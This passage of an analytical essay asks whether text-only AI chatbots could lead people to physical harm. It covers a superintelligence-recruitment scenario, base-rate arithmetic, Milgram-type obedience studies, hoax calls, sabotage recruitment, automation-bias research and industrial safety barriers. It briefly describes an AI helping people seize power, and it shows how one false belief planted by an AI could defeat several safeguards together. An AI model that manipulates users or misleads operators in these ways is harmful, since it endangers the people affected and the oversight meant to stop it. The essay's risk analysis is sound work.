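The other reply is that a system need not persuade everyone. *Slightly Super Persuasion Will Do*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, makes an extreme version of this argument. It recounts a debate with a friend who held that a software flaw remains until someone fixes it, but people notice strange events and push back against anyone who tries to gain power over them. The post answers that Lenin and Hitler took power despite such resistance, and that a superintelligent AI could need less luck than they did. It could help many ambitious people at once, drop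 those who got nowhere and give more help to those who made progress. Chatbots already reach almost a billion people, so it would have many candidates to choose from.

One reader of the post suspected that AI would surpass humans at mathematics long before persuasion, because evolution has shaped the human mind much more for persuading others than for proving theorems. Feedback on persuasion is also slow, since a computer can check a proof quickly but a change of mind may take months to show. Another reader noted that the cult leader Charles Manson controlled followers with drugs and power games as well as words. These are good reasons to doubt that a machine could recruit an army, but they are much weaker objections to the four-premise argument, which requires neither superhuman skill nor followers who work together.

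The friend's point about resistance still matters for accidental harm. Once a chatbot has contributed to an injury, its developer can retrain it, journalists can warn the public and families can watch for the signs. These responses make later cases less frequent. But people can react only to harm they have noticed, and a death that follows months of private conversation may look like any other until someone reads the transcript.

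### A billion users and one chosen target

Suppose that a chatbot has a billion users, and that each has a 1 in 100 million chance per year of seriously hurting someone because of what it writes. The expected number of people who do so is the number of users multiplied by the chance for each:

1,000,000,000 × 1/100,000,000 = 10 people a year.

If the cases are independent, the number in a year will nearly always fall between 4 and 17. The chance of a year with none is e^(−10), or about 1 in 22,000.

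Suppose someone wants to use the chatbot to make one particular person do harm, such as the night engineer at a certain dam. At the same rate, the chance of success is 1 in 100 million a year, or about 1 in 2.5 million over a 40-year career. A deliberate campaign would presumably work better than an ordinary chat, but it would have to be 50 million times as effective to have an even chance of success within a year.

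This difference explains how both sides can be right. Caplan imagined one listener, chosen in advance, with no wish to die. Most people can be confident that a chatbot will not talk them into an atrocity, and almost all of them will be correct. But while targeted harm requires success with a particular person, accidental harm requires only that someone reacts badly, and nobody has to know beforehand who it will be.

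Between these extremes, the danger depends on how many people would serve an attacker's purpose. If each has a chance p of acting, the chance that at least one of n people acts is 1 − (1 − p)^n. At the original rate, an attacker who needs any one of 10,000 dam engineers to act has a 1 in 10,000 chance per year. If messages written for engineers were a thousand times as effective as ordinary chats, that chance would rise to almost 10 percent. The portfolio argument is right about this much, but the attacker still could not choose which dam would fail, or when.

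The number of cases falls, however, when the harm requires a rare ability. If one user in a thousand operates dangerous machinery, and these operators are no more susceptible than other users, then a million users produce 0.01 cases a year, or one per century. There is no comparable reduction for beatings or house fires, which require no rare skill or access. The argument is therefore strongest for common kinds of violence and weakest for disasters that only a few people could cause.

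An average also hides differences between users. The total would still be ten a year if 999 million users had no chance of acting and the remaining million each had a chance of 1 in 100,000. An attacker who could identify that million would have better than average odds with each of them, though still very poor ones. The cases also may not be independent, because the users of one chatbot may all be talking to the same model, whereas a billion human advisers would make different mistakes. An update that made the model more likely to encourage delusions could raise the danger for all susceptible users at once.

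The calculation does not show that ten people a year actually do this. The rate of 1 in 100 million is an assumption, and the answer changes in proportion to it:

| Assumed yearly chance per user | Expected cases among a billion users | Chance that one chosen user acts within ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 million | 1,000 a year | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1 in 100 million | 10 a year | 1 in 10 million |
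| 1 in 10 billion | 1 every ten years | 1 in 1 billion |

People cannot choose between these rows by intuition, because each of the chances feels like zero. Crime statistics would not help much either. Suppose that, among a billion users, 1 in 100,000 would kill someone in a given year even if chatbots did not exist. That is 10,000 killers, many of whom will have asked a chatbot something beforehand. Their number would vary by about 100 from year to year by chance, so nobody could detect ten additional killers in the total. A chatbot might also talk some people out of violence. If it stopped thirty people from killing and encouraged ten others to kill, killings would fall overall, but ten people would still have killed because of what it wrote. To estimate how often that happens, researchers have to look at individual cases and at experiments that compare people who received the words with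 people who did not.

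## People who did physical harm on instructions from a distance

The four-premise argument requires that words from a distant, unseen source have already led some people to do physical harm. The evidence, none of which involves AI, includes laboratory experiments, telephone hoaxes, sabotage that strangers arranged over messaging apps, and a suicide that followed a long exchange of text messages. The experiments are especially useful because the researchers also counted the people who refused.

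### Milgram's telephone condition

*Obedience to Authority* (1974) describes experiments that Stanley Milgram ran at Yale University in the early 1960s. A volunteer who thought he was helping with a memory study sat at a panel of thirty switches, labeled from 15 to 450 volts. A man in another room, with an electrode on his wrist, had to learn pairs of words. For each mistake, the volunteer was told to give him a shock, one switch stronger than the last. The man was an actor and the shocks were fake. He complained of pain at 120 volts, demanded his release at 150 and screamed at 270. Whenever the volunteer hesitated, the experimenter told him to continue. The experimenter made no threats and had no way to punish anyone who stopped.

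When the experimenter sat a few feet away, 26 of 40 volunteers continued to the maximum of 450 volts. In another version, the experimenter explained the task in person, then left the laboratory and gave his orders by telephone. Only 9 of 40 then reached 450 volts, a difference too large to attribute to chance. Several of the others avoided openly refusing by assuring him that they were raising the voltage while they pressed the weakest switch. When he came back into the room, he could often get people who had refused by phone to give further shocks.

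Haslam, Loughnan and Perry (2014), in *Meta-Milgram*, combined 21 versions of the experiment with 740 participants, of whom 43.6 percent went to 450 volts. Five versions are most relevant to instructions from a distance:

| Version | Went to 450 volts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Experimenter in the room | 26 of 40 | 65% |
| Experimenter leaves recorded instructions | 15 of 40 | 37.5% |
| Experimenter on the telephone | 9 of 40 | 22.5% |
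| Experimenter in the room, but two fellow volunteers refuse | 4 of 40 | 10% |
| Experimenter in the room, but the volunteer chooses each shock | 1 of 40 | 2.5% |

The last row is the closest to a control group. When nobody told the volunteers to increase the shocks, almost none went to the maximum, so the orders mattered much more than any wish to hurt the man. Recorded instructions produced at least as much obedience as live telephone calls, although the difference between 15 and 9 could easily be chance. Because a recording can't answer objections, this suggests that some people will follow distant instructions even without a persuasive conversation. After allowing for other differences between versions, Haslam and colleagues found that the odds of full obedience were about a third as high when the experimenter was absent.

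One explanation is that many people obeyed to avoid a confrontation. Grzyb and Dolinski (2025), in *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner*, cite an analysis that divided the versions of Milgram's experiment by whether volunteers had to defy the experimenter openly in order to stop. An average of 54.61 percent went to the end in versions that required open defiance, compared with 11.25 percent in those that did not. If this explanation is right, a chatbot should be less able to make people obey than even a voice on the telephone, because a user can close the chat window without offending anyone.

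### Later criticism and partial replications

Many of Milgram's volunteers may have suspected that the shocks were fake. *Credibility and Incredulity in Milgram's Obedience Experiments* analyzed an unpublished study by Milgram's assistant, Taketo Murata. In 18 of 23 versions of the experiment, volunteers who fully believed they were causing pain gave weaker shocks on average than those who had doubts. *New analysis suggests most Milgram participants realised the "obedience experiments" were not really dangerous* (Jarrett, 2017) described an analysis of 91 interviews held just after the sessions, in which most participants doubted that anyone had been seriously harmed. So the 9 people who obeyed orders given by telephone probably include some who thought nobody was suffering, and the share who would knowingly injure a stranger on a caller's orders is probably lower than 22.5 percent.

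Petrova (2026), in *Audio tapes reveal mass rule-breaking in Milgram's obedience experiments*, reported on a study by David Kaposi and David Sumeghy of 136 recordings of the sessions. Every shock was supposed to be part of a five-step routine that included reading out a question and announcing the voltage. None of the fully obedient volunteers followed the routine throughout, and on average they broke it in 48.4 percent of their shocks. Many read the next question over the man's screams, which made it impossible for him to answer. Volunteers who eventually quit had broken the routine less often, in 30.6 percent of their shocks. Kaposi and Sumeghy doubt that the obedient volunteers were willingly serving science, since they had stopped following the experiment's procedure. It isn't clear from the tapes whether panic, forgetfulness or something else explains their behavior.

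*Manufacturing Pessimism*, a 2026 paper, argues that Milgram adjusted his procedure until it produced high obedience, and that he and others then reported the results selectively. It accepts that the experiments show that situations influence behavior, but objects to treating them as a verdict on human nature. The premise that instructions from a distance can lead people to do harm depends only on the influence of situations.

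For ethical reasons, researchers today stop the procedure at 150 volts. In the Polish experiment by Grzyb and Dolinski, 36 of 40 people reached that point. Among another 40, who had first taught the learner the material, 31 did, a difference that could be due to chance. These figures are not comparable with Milgram's, although they look worse. The 150-volt limit is only a third of the way up the panel, and the researchers had also cut the learner's final cry to be let out, which gave people a strong reason to stop in Milgram's version. The experimenter was present, so the result supports Milgram's general finding about obedience but doesn't test instructions given by telephone.

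In another experiment, published in 1966 by the psychiatrist Charles Hofling, an unknown doctor telephoned nurses on duty in a hospital and ordered 20 milligrams of an unfamiliar drug for a patient, twice the maximum dose on the label. Hospital rules did not allow such orders by phone. Of the 22 nurses, 21 were ready to give the drug, which was actually harmless, before an observer stopped them. But when other researchers repeated the test in 1977 with a drug the nurses knew, and let them talk to colleagues, only 2 of 18 were ready to comply. Whether people obey a caller seems to depend heavily on how much they already know and whether they can ask someone else.

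### Hoax calls to restaurants and hotels

From 1994 to 2004, a man claiming to be a police officer called fast-food restaurants and grocery stores across the United States. He typically told the manager that an employee was under suspicion and that the manager had to detain and search her for the police. More than 70 such calls were reported in 30 states. McDonald's restaurants alone received more than 30, according to Employment Law Report's *Kentucky Court of Appeals Upholds $6 Million Verdict*.

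The best-known call reached a McDonald's in Mount Washington, Kentucky, in 2004. An assistant manager held an 18-year-old worker in a back office for hours while the caller's demands escalated step by step to a strip search. When the assistant manager had to go back to work, the caller had her bring in her fiancé to guard the worker, and he sexually abused the worker on the caller's instructions. The call ended after a maintenance worker refused to take part. The assistant manager then phoned her own boss, whom the caller had claimed to have on another line, and learned that the caller had lied.

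The caller relied on a false claim to authority, the urgency of a police matter and a listener who stayed on the line instead of checking. He used no force and offered no money. Nobody knows how many managers refused, since those who hung up quickly had little reason to report the call.

The courts divided responsibility among several people and a company. The fiancé went to prison. The assistant manager lost her job and entered an Alford plea, accepting a conviction without admitting guilt. A jury acquitted the man whom police had arrested as the caller, so no court has established who made the calls. In the worker's lawsuit, a jury split the blame equally between McDonald's and the caller, according to ABA Journal's *$6.1 M Award in McDonald's Strip Search*. The assistant manager also sued as a victim of the deception and won. ABA Journal's *Appeals Court OKs $5M in Punitives for Victim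 of Phone Hoax* reports that in 2009 the appeals court upheld $5 million in punitive damages for the worker but cut the assistant manager's from $1 million to $400,000. McDonald's settled the case the next year.

The court held McDonald's liable because its managers knew about the calls and consciously decided not to warn or train restaurant staff, according to Horvitz & Levy, a law firm that specializes in appeals. McDonald's disputed this in a statement that ABC News published as *McDonald's Response*, saying it had warned restaurant managers several times before the 2004 call and that its manual forbade staff to search anyone.

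Other courts were less willing to hold the restaurant liable. *Fast Food Strip-Search Hoax* (Trial Ad Notes, 2006) describes a case from Hinesville, Georgia, in which a federal district court ruled that McDonald's was not liable but let the claims against the local franchise owner continue. Overlawyered, a blog that criticizes excessive litigation, noted that courts had generally dismissed such suits. The Kentucky decision still matters for AI developers because it made a company pay for an injury that resulted from a stranger's words, on the ground that the company could have foreseen it.

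Another group of callers got people to damage buildings. Pranknet, an online community that a Canadian man ran from Ontario, was most active from 2009 to 2011. Its members called hotels and restaurants while others listened in a chat room. They posed as fire alarm technicians, front-desk staff or corporate managers, and typically claimed there was an emergency that required immediate action. Employees and guests set off sprinklers and broke windows, believing they were preventing something worse. The group is linked to nearly 60 incidents and more than $60,000 in damage.

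Most of these listeners were trying to protect people, unlike Milgram's volunteers, who could hear that they were hurting someone. Once they believed the caller, breaking a window seemed like the right thing to do. Nobody counted the refusals here either, and no well-known court judgment has divided the losses among the callers, the employees and their employers.

### Recruits and fraud victims who set fires

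Western governments accuse Russian intelligence services of using social media and messaging apps to recruit strangers for sabotage in Europe. Russia denies this. The recruiter usually offers payment, often in cryptocurrency. The recruits may never learn who is paying them or what the job is for. Each can do a small task, such as photographing a depot or delivering a parcel, without knowing the whole plan.

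One such plot led to a fire in March 2024 at a warehouse in Leyton, east London, that belonged to a business with Ukrainian owners. A young British man had contacted an account linked to the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary organization, on the app Telegram. He then found others to start the fire for money. Prosecutors charged seven people. A jury convicted three men of arson and acquitted the driver, and in 2025 a judge sentenced the organizer, who had pleaded guilty, to 17 years in prison. The anonymous recruiter behind the account was never tried. The recruiter refused to pay for the fire, complaining that the men had acted before getting approval, so the promise of money had been enough to get it started.

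These recruits needed less persuasion than the restaurant managers did. They knew that arson was a crime and did it for a reward, and the organizer had made contact himself. An unknown but presumably very large number of people read such offers and ignored them. Text mostly helped with coordination, by letting someone in another country find willing people, give them a target and avoid arrest.

In Russia, the people who started fires were often victims of fraud. Since the invasion of Ukraine in 2022, telephone fraudsters have led many Russians, including pensioners, to attack banks, military enlistment offices and police vehicles. Waves of these attacks came in the summer of 2023 and in December 2024. The fraudster often took the victim's savings first, then posed as a bank employee or security officer and said that an attack would help recover the money or catch the thieves. Victims who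 had believed the fraudster's first story had a reason to believe this one too, and some feared prosecution if they refused.

Russian authorities blame Ukrainian call centers and intelligence services, but their accounts are hard to check. Many attacks on enlistment offices were deliberate protests against the war or mobilization, and people under arrest have a motive to blame a caller. Still, fraud is a plausible explanation for many cases, especially where the attacker had lost money beforehand and had no history of political activity. The courts have treated these victims as offenders, and prosecutors have charged some with terrorism, while most of the callers have remained out of reach.

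### Commonwealth v. Carter

The exchanges in *Commonwealth v. Carter* are closer to a conversation with a chatbot. Conrad Roy, an 18-year-old in Massachusetts, died by suicide in July 2014. He and his girlfriend, 17-year-old Michelle Carter, had met in person only a few times and communicated mostly by text message and telephone. Roy had long suffered from depression and had often told Carter that he wanted to die. In the days before his death, she repeatedly urged him to kill himself.

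Carter influenced Roy through his trust in her and her repeated urging, at a time when he was confiding in her more than in people who might have stopped him. She claimed no official authority and offered no money. On the night he died, he broke off the attempt in fear, and she told him over the phone to go back. No recording of the call exists, and the main evidence of what she said was a message she later sent to a friend.

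In 2017 a judge convicted Carter of involuntary manslaughter. He found that she caused Roy's death by telling him to go back and then doing nothing to get help, though she knew he was in danger. He did not rest the verdict on the text messages alone, because Roy had interrupted the chain of events by stopping. The state's highest court upheld the conviction in 2019. It had already rejected the argument that words alone can never be enough for manslaughter, reasoning that Carter's pressure could have overwhelmed any will Roy still had to resist. She received a 15-month prison term and served about 11 months.

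One objection to this reasoning is that Roy made his own choice and might have died anyway. He had wanted to die before Carter began to encourage him, and nobody can know what he would have done without her. The court held that another person's pressure can also be a cause, without denying that he acted. Its decision does not make every cruel message a homicide, since it concerned someone who knew him well, knew how ill he was and spoke to him at the decisive moment.

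Pressure was enough to convict in Massachusetts, but Minnesota's highest court required proof of assistance. William Melchert-Dinkel, a nurse, had posed online as a young woman and entered into false suicide pacts with depressed people. In 2014 the court held that free speech protects merely encouraging or advising suicide, but that the state could punish him for assisting it, even if the assistance consisted only of words. A lower court then convicted him on that basis, and he spent 178 days in jail.

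### The failures that nobody counted

The main objection to using these cases is that people know about them because the words appeared to work. A manager who laughs at a fake police officer does not make the news, nor does someone who deletes an offer of money for arson. Suppose about 70 managers obeyed the restaurant caller. That would be one manager in ten if he called 700 restaurants but one in a thousand if he called 70,000, and the reported cases are consistent with either rate.

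Selection bias also makes it hard to identify what worked. Most of the successful callers claimed authority and created urgency, but the unsuccessful ones may have done the same. The difference may have been the listener's temperament, a busy evening or the absence of a skeptical coworker. For the same reason, readers can't use a list of the techniques in these cases to reproduce the harm reliably or to estimate how dangerous a system that used them would be.

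Melchert-Dinkel said that he had discussed suicide with up to 20 people and believed that about five of them had died. These figures do not measure how many deaths his messages caused, because he could not confirm most of the deaths and he sought out people who were already suicidal, some of whom might have died if he had never written to them.

Experiments avoid much of this selection problem because researchers decide in advance whom to count. The counts for Hofling's nurses and Milgram's telephone volunteers include everyone who refused. Obedience in such experiments still ranges from 2 in 18 to 21 in 22, depending on the situation. Selection is therefore a serious objection to any estimate of how common such obedience is, but a weak objection to the premise that it happens, which the restaurant calls alone establish.

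### What a text-only AI system shares with these people

Like the callers, a text-only AI system can answer objections and lead a person toward an act in small steps, and it can do this with many people at once.

A text-only AI cannot easily pass for someone with power. The managers obeyed because they thought a police officer was on the phone, but people who open a chatbot usually know it is a machine. A synthetic voice would not change this, since the caller's power came from who the managers thought he was. A machine may still have some authority of its own. Science in Poland describes a version of Milgram's experiment in which a humanoid robot gave the orders. Two people withdrew, the same number as under a human experimenter. In a later study of people doing assigned tasks, SWPS University reported that 63 percent obeyed a robot supervisor and 75 percent obeyed a human one. Both robots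 had a body, and a university had put them in charge, so a chatbot on someone's phone would probably have less authority.

A text-only system also has no money and cannot carry out a threat. It could make false promises, but the men in Leyton acted on a promise that they believed came from a real organization. The fake police officer could not have arrested anyone either. A promise or threat can work if the listener believes it, but a chatbot's user has less reason to. If a person uses the system to write messages under a false name, however, the reader may think the messages come from an employer or a police officer, and that person can supply the money.

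Another difference is that the hoax callers started the conversation, while a text-only system has to wait for someone to write to it. The callers chose the target and the moment, and they kept people on the line to give them no time to think.

These differences matter least in cases like Carter's. She had no official position, money or power to punish Roy, and he could have stopped answering her. But he trusted her, she knew his fears, and she was available whenever he wrote, all of which can also be true of a companion chatbot. However, the judge found that her decisive act came during a phone call, when she knew that Roy was in danger and had just changed his mind. A chatbot would have that information only if the user provided it.

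## Dangerous machinery: when operators follow wrong instructions and what stops them

A chatbot has less authority than a police officer, but people take advice from machines every day, sometimes while operating dangerous equipment. The fourth premise, that the checks on harmful acts sometimes fail, is easier to test in this setting than elsewhere. Researchers can deliberately give people wrong advice and count how many follow it, and accident investigators can reconstruct which safeguards failed.

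### Automation bias and misplaced trust

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when other evidence contradicts it. It can lead an operator to act on a wrong recommendation, or to overlook a problem because the system did not flag it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed suggestions labeled as AI. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort, or when they viewed AI favorably.

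*Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (Robinette, Li and colleagues, 2016) tested whether people would trust a robot during an apparent fire. The robot first guided each of 26 participants in an ordinary task, and it guided half of them badly. Minutes later, the researchers released artificial smoke and set off fire alarms. All 26 followed the robot, including those who had just seen it make mistakes.

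According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?*, the researchers suggested that participants may have had other reasons for following the robot, such as knowing they were safe, wanting to be polite or thinking the experiment required it. Only a mistake during the emergency itself persuaded people to stop following the robot, and even then some followed its directions toward a dark room blocked by furniture. The study had so few participants and no real fire, so it can't show how many people would follow a robot into danger. It is better evidence that an earlier mistake may do little to reduce trust.

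Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) simulated a drone mission in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*. Participants saw eight images in quick succession, half marked with an enemy symbol and half with a civilian one. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to recall whether it had been marked as enemy or civilian. After a robot gave its opinion, they could change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile. The robot had introduced itself as fallible, but participants did not know that its opinions were random.

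In the laboratory, 135 people changed their answers 58.3 percent of the time when the robot disagreed, and 423 people online did so 67.3 percent of the time. The online group's first answers were right in 65 percent of trials, but accuracy fell to 41.3 percent, worse than guessing, when the robot disagreed. One version of the online robot introduced itself aloud, then gave its opinions only in a text box. People still changed their answers 65.1 percent of the time, so a humanlike body and voice added little.

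The task was designed to make people unsure and never told them whether they were right, so they could not discover that the robot was useless. They had no military training, and the researchers note that the task does not resemble real targeting. Confidence offered some protection, since participants who kept their answers had been more confident in them at the start. People also seem less willing to defer to a robot on moral questions. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a military field study, participants often doubted that a robot adviser understood right and wrong, and none described following it blindly.

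### Clinicians who receive wrong advice from a language model

Much of the evidence about skilled workers and language models comes from medicine. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial in Pakistan with 44 physicians who had all taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI answers critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. About 70 percent did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted serious errors in three of the six recommendations. This group averaged 73.3 percent on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9 percent for the group that received sound advice.

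Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, studied a model's own mistakes; planted errors may be more frequent or more convincing. Forty-six physicians answered questions about skin disease, then saw an AI system's answer with citations and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent, but the citations also made wrong answers more convincing. When the system was wrong and a physician had been right, the physician kept the right answer in 23 of 25 cases if none of the citations seemed to support the system, and in only 8 of 23 if at least one did.

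Such results look more or less alarming depending on the denominator. In this study, physicians changed a right answer to a wrong one in 23 of 736 decisions, or 3 percent. But when wrong advice contradicted a right answer, they abandoned that answer about 35 percent of the time. Many reassuring figures use all decisions as the denominator. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found that pathology experts gave up a correct judgment after wrong AI advice in 38 of 560 assessments, or 7 percent. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), pathologists adopted a harmful AI error in only 12 of 5,264 readings. Experts who use an accurate system seldom receive wrong advice, so these low rates do not show that they would reject it.

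There is better evidence that expertise helps. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found much weaker signs of automation bias, or none, in studies that gave experts tasks from their own work. Many of the studies with stronger effects used online workers, who earn more by finishing quickly and have little reason to check an answer.

Clinicians sometimes follow potentially harmful advice from a language model, but its advice can also make care safer. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, reviewed 1,469 consultations at 16 clinics in Kenya. The model gave a potentially harmful recommendation in 115 of them. Clinicians fully adopted 25, partly adopted 42 and did not act on 48. Follow-up reviews found no resulting harm to patients. The clinicians' first notes had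 raised safety concerns in 547 consultations, and the model's advice removed or reduced the risk in 118 of these.

Clinicians can also trust a model too little. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, a randomized trial, experts reviewed 1,000 cases in which a model had issued a red alert about a clinician's notes. They judged its advice mostly or definitely safe and appropriate in 918 cases, but clinicians followed it fully in only 195. Telling operators to distrust AI would therefore cause some accidents as well as prevent some.

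### The Überlingen collision

On the night of July 1, 2002, a Russian passenger jet and a cargo plane collided at almost 35,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on board. Both planes carried TCAS, a system that detects nearby aircraft and warns pilots of a possible collision. The systems on the two planes coordinate, telling one crew to climb and the other to descend, but the pilots have to carry out the maneuver themselves.

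BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), the official German account, reconstructs the last minute from the flight recorders:

| Seconds before the collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS alerts both crews to nearby traffic. |
| 43 | The air traffic controller in Zurich tells the Russian crew to descend quickly. |
| 36 | TCAS instructs the Russian crew to climb and the cargo crew to descend. |
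| 33 | The Russian copilot points out the instruction to climb. The pilot in command answers that the controller is guiding them down. |
| 29 | The controller repeats the order to descend. |
| 13 | The cargo crew reports its descent by radio, but the controller does not hear. |
| 8 | TCAS instructs the Russian crew to climb faster, and the copilot speaks up again. |
| 0 | The planes collide. |

The crew did not follow the TCAS instruction to climb because they had already committed to a descent, which the controller had ordered seven seconds earlier. BFU believes they would have followed TCAS if the controller had not spoken first. When he repeated the order, it seemed to confirm their choice, though he did not know about the TCAS instruction. He also told them that the other plane was to their right, when it was approaching from the left.

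The crew trusted a person over a machine, so this was not automation bias. It is still relevant to text-only AI because it shows that a correct alarm may fail to override an instruction from a source people already trust. But an air traffic controller has far more authority over pilots than a chatbot does, and the crew had only seconds to decide.

### Dangerous advice that looks safe

The order to descend sounded like a safety measure. Written advice can also be dangerous without sounding so, and Mei and colleagues called such advice covertly unsafe text. *SafeText* (Levy, Allaway and colleagues, 2022) introduced the first benchmark for it, which paired safe and unsafe advice for everyday situations. The language models of the time sometimes generated unsafe advice and had difficulty rejecting it. Mei and colleagues argued that false, incomplete and incompatible advice each need a different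 remedy. For example, a fact-check could catch a false statement but not a true one that leaves out a vital warning.

Later benchmarks rely more on real accidents and test models that direct robots. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (2025) based its test scenarios on hospital injury reports. *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks* (2026) tested whether plans for 12,279 robot tasks would work and whether they were safe. The leading models scored close to the maximum on planning ability, but the three best models scored 71 to 81 percent on safety awareness. A text-only system with the same weakness could write workable but hazardous instructions for a person to carry out.

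A model that is safe in conversation may not be safe when it acts. To measure this failure, which text-based safety tests miss, *SayDo* (2026) tested six models that controlled simulated robots in eleven tasks, with hazards such as mixing bleach and acid or using fire near fabric. None of these benchmarks measures whether a person would notice the hazard before acting on a model's advice.

In a case that doctors in Seattle published in 2025, a 60-year-old man did not notice the danger of replacing the table salt in his diet with sodium bromide. He was worried about the chloride in salt and made the change after consulting ChatGPT. Live Science's *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT* reports that he bought the compound online and used it for three months. He developed bromism, a form of poisoning that can cause psychosis. According to Dolan (2025), in *His psychosis was a mystery—until doctors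 learned about ChatGPT's health advice*, he arrived at the hospital convinced that his neighbor was poisoning him. He soon began to hallucinate and was placed on an involuntary psychiatric hold. His blood tests contained clues, but according to Psychiatric Times (2025), they did not point to bromism until the doctors learned of his long exposure.

BOOM's *Study Links ChatGPT Diet Advice To Rare Case Of Bromide Toxicity* points out that the doctors never saw the man's conversation, so nobody can say whether ChatGPT recommended eating bromide. *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, 2025) reports that when the doctors asked ChatGPT 3.5 what could replace chloride, its answer included bromide and said that the context mattered, but gave no specific health warning. Bromide can replace chloride for some purposes, such as cleaning,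 so the advice may have been true for a use that the man did not have in mind. OpenAI pointed Live Science to its terms, which say that its services are not for diagnosing or treating health conditions, but those terms did not prevent the poisoning.

### Barriers between an instruction and an injury

Only the man's own knowledge could have stopped him. Industrial sites usually put several barriers between a bad decision and an injury, most commonly training, written procedures, a second person's approval, mechanical interlocks and automatic shutdown.

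Training helps operators recognize bad advice, but it does not always stop them from following it. The physicians in Pakistan had taken a course on this problem. Long experience with the task may protect people better. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms alongside suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7 to 19.8 percent among inexperienced readers and from 82.3 to 45.5 percent among very experienced ones.

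A warning at the moment of decision can also help. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* tested this with 72 physicians who had received AI training. Those who saw ChatGPT's general accuracy and a traffic-light rating for each of its recommendations scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who saw only the recommendations. The ratings came from three other language models, so this method would help less with an error that all the models shared.

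Written procedures let people make hard decisions in advance, when nobody is rushing them. A rule to call back on a known number, for example, could have stopped many of the hoax calls that led staff to damage buildings. But procedures only help if people read them and they don't contradict each other. In Zurich, the controllers had not read the instructions about maintenance work that night. The Russian crew's manual prohibited maneuvers against a TCAS instruction, yet it also described air traffic control as the basic system for avoiding collisions. BFU recommended that pilots always follow TCAS, even against a controller's order. Code7700's *Case Study DHL 611 & Bashkirskie Avialinii 2937* says that the International Civil Aviation Organization, which sets worldwide standards, now agrees.

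A second person can stop a mistake only if that person is present, has independent information and can make others listen. The Russian copilot who noticed the conflict had no official role on the flight, and the pilots did not discuss his objection. In Zurich, a second controller was on duty but had gone to rest, a practice managers had tolerated for years. Workers may also wrongly treat a chatbot's answer as an independent second opinion. *Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology* warns of a loop in which a clinician's mistaken guess steers the model's answer, which then appears to confirm the guess. As a safeguard, the clinician and the model could each record a judgment before either receives the other's.

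Mechanical interlocks do not depend on what anyone believes. An interlock makes a dangerous action impossible under certain conditions, as when a microwave oven will not run with its door open. In the crane example, a device that blocks overweight lifts would have kept the panel on the ground no matter how persuasive the message was. Someone with tools and access may be able to disable an interlock, but a persuasive system would have to talk the operator into doing that too, which takes time and is more obviously wrong than following the original instruction.

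An automatic shutdown, or trip, stops a process when sensors detect a dangerous condition, such as excessive pressure. Unlike TCAS, it acts without a person's agreement. People can still override it if they think it is mistaken or inconvenient. *All models are wrong, but some are useful*, a process-safety newsletter, gives "we always bypass that trip at startup" as an example of an informal practice that safety records may miss. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, emergency cooling started automatically, but operators cut it back because misleading instruments led them to think the reactor held too much water, and part of the core melted.

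### Three barriers and one false belief

Suppose a text-only system gives a chemical plant operator a dangerous instruction. An accident requires three failures. The operator must accept the instruction, which happens 1 time in 10. A supervisor must approve it, which happens 1 time in 20. The automatic shutdown must also fail, which happens 1 time in 1,000. These rates are invented for illustration. If the failures are independent, the chance of an accident is their product:

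1/10 × 1/20 × 1/1,000 = 1/200,000.

A thousand such instructions would cause 0.005 accidents on average. Two mediocre human checks and one good machine check make the plant very safe, as long as one barrier's failure does not make the others more likely to fail.

A single false belief can weaken all three barriers. Suppose the AI wrongly says that a pressure sensor reads too high. If the operator believes this, the dangerous instruction looks reasonable. The supervisor hears about the supposed fault from the operator and approves the instruction. Both now expect the shutdown system to stop the plant unnecessarily, so they may bypass it.

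Assume that this belief takes hold in 1 case in 100, and that when it does, the operator goes along 90 percent of the time, the supervisor approves 80 percent of the time and the shutdown is out of action 50 percent of the time. The chance of an accident in those cases is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.36. If the original rates apply in the other 99 cases, the overall chance is:

0.01 × 0.36 + 0.99 × 1/200,000 ≈ 0.0036, or about 1 in 280.

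The belief takes hold only 1 percent of the time, but those cases account for almost all the accidents and make the danger about 720 times as great as before. Another supervisor who relies on the same account of the sensor would prevent few of them.

Protecting one barrier from the belief would help much more. Suppose the shutdown uses separate sensors and nobody in the control room can bypass it, so it still fails only 1 time in 1,000. The overall chance of an accident falls to about 1 in 82,000, even if the operator and supervisor are as easy to mislead as before.

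At Überlingen, several separate safeguards were also unavailable at the same time. Maintenance had put the radar into a reduced mode without the visual alarm that would have warned the controller about two and a half minutes before the collision. The direct telephone lines to neighboring control centers were out and the backup line was faulty, so a controller in Karlsruhe who saw the danger on his own system tried to call Zurich but could not get through. Multiplying the safeguards' usual failure rates would have given far too low an estimate of the danger that night.

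### Cars, home workshops and medicine cabinets

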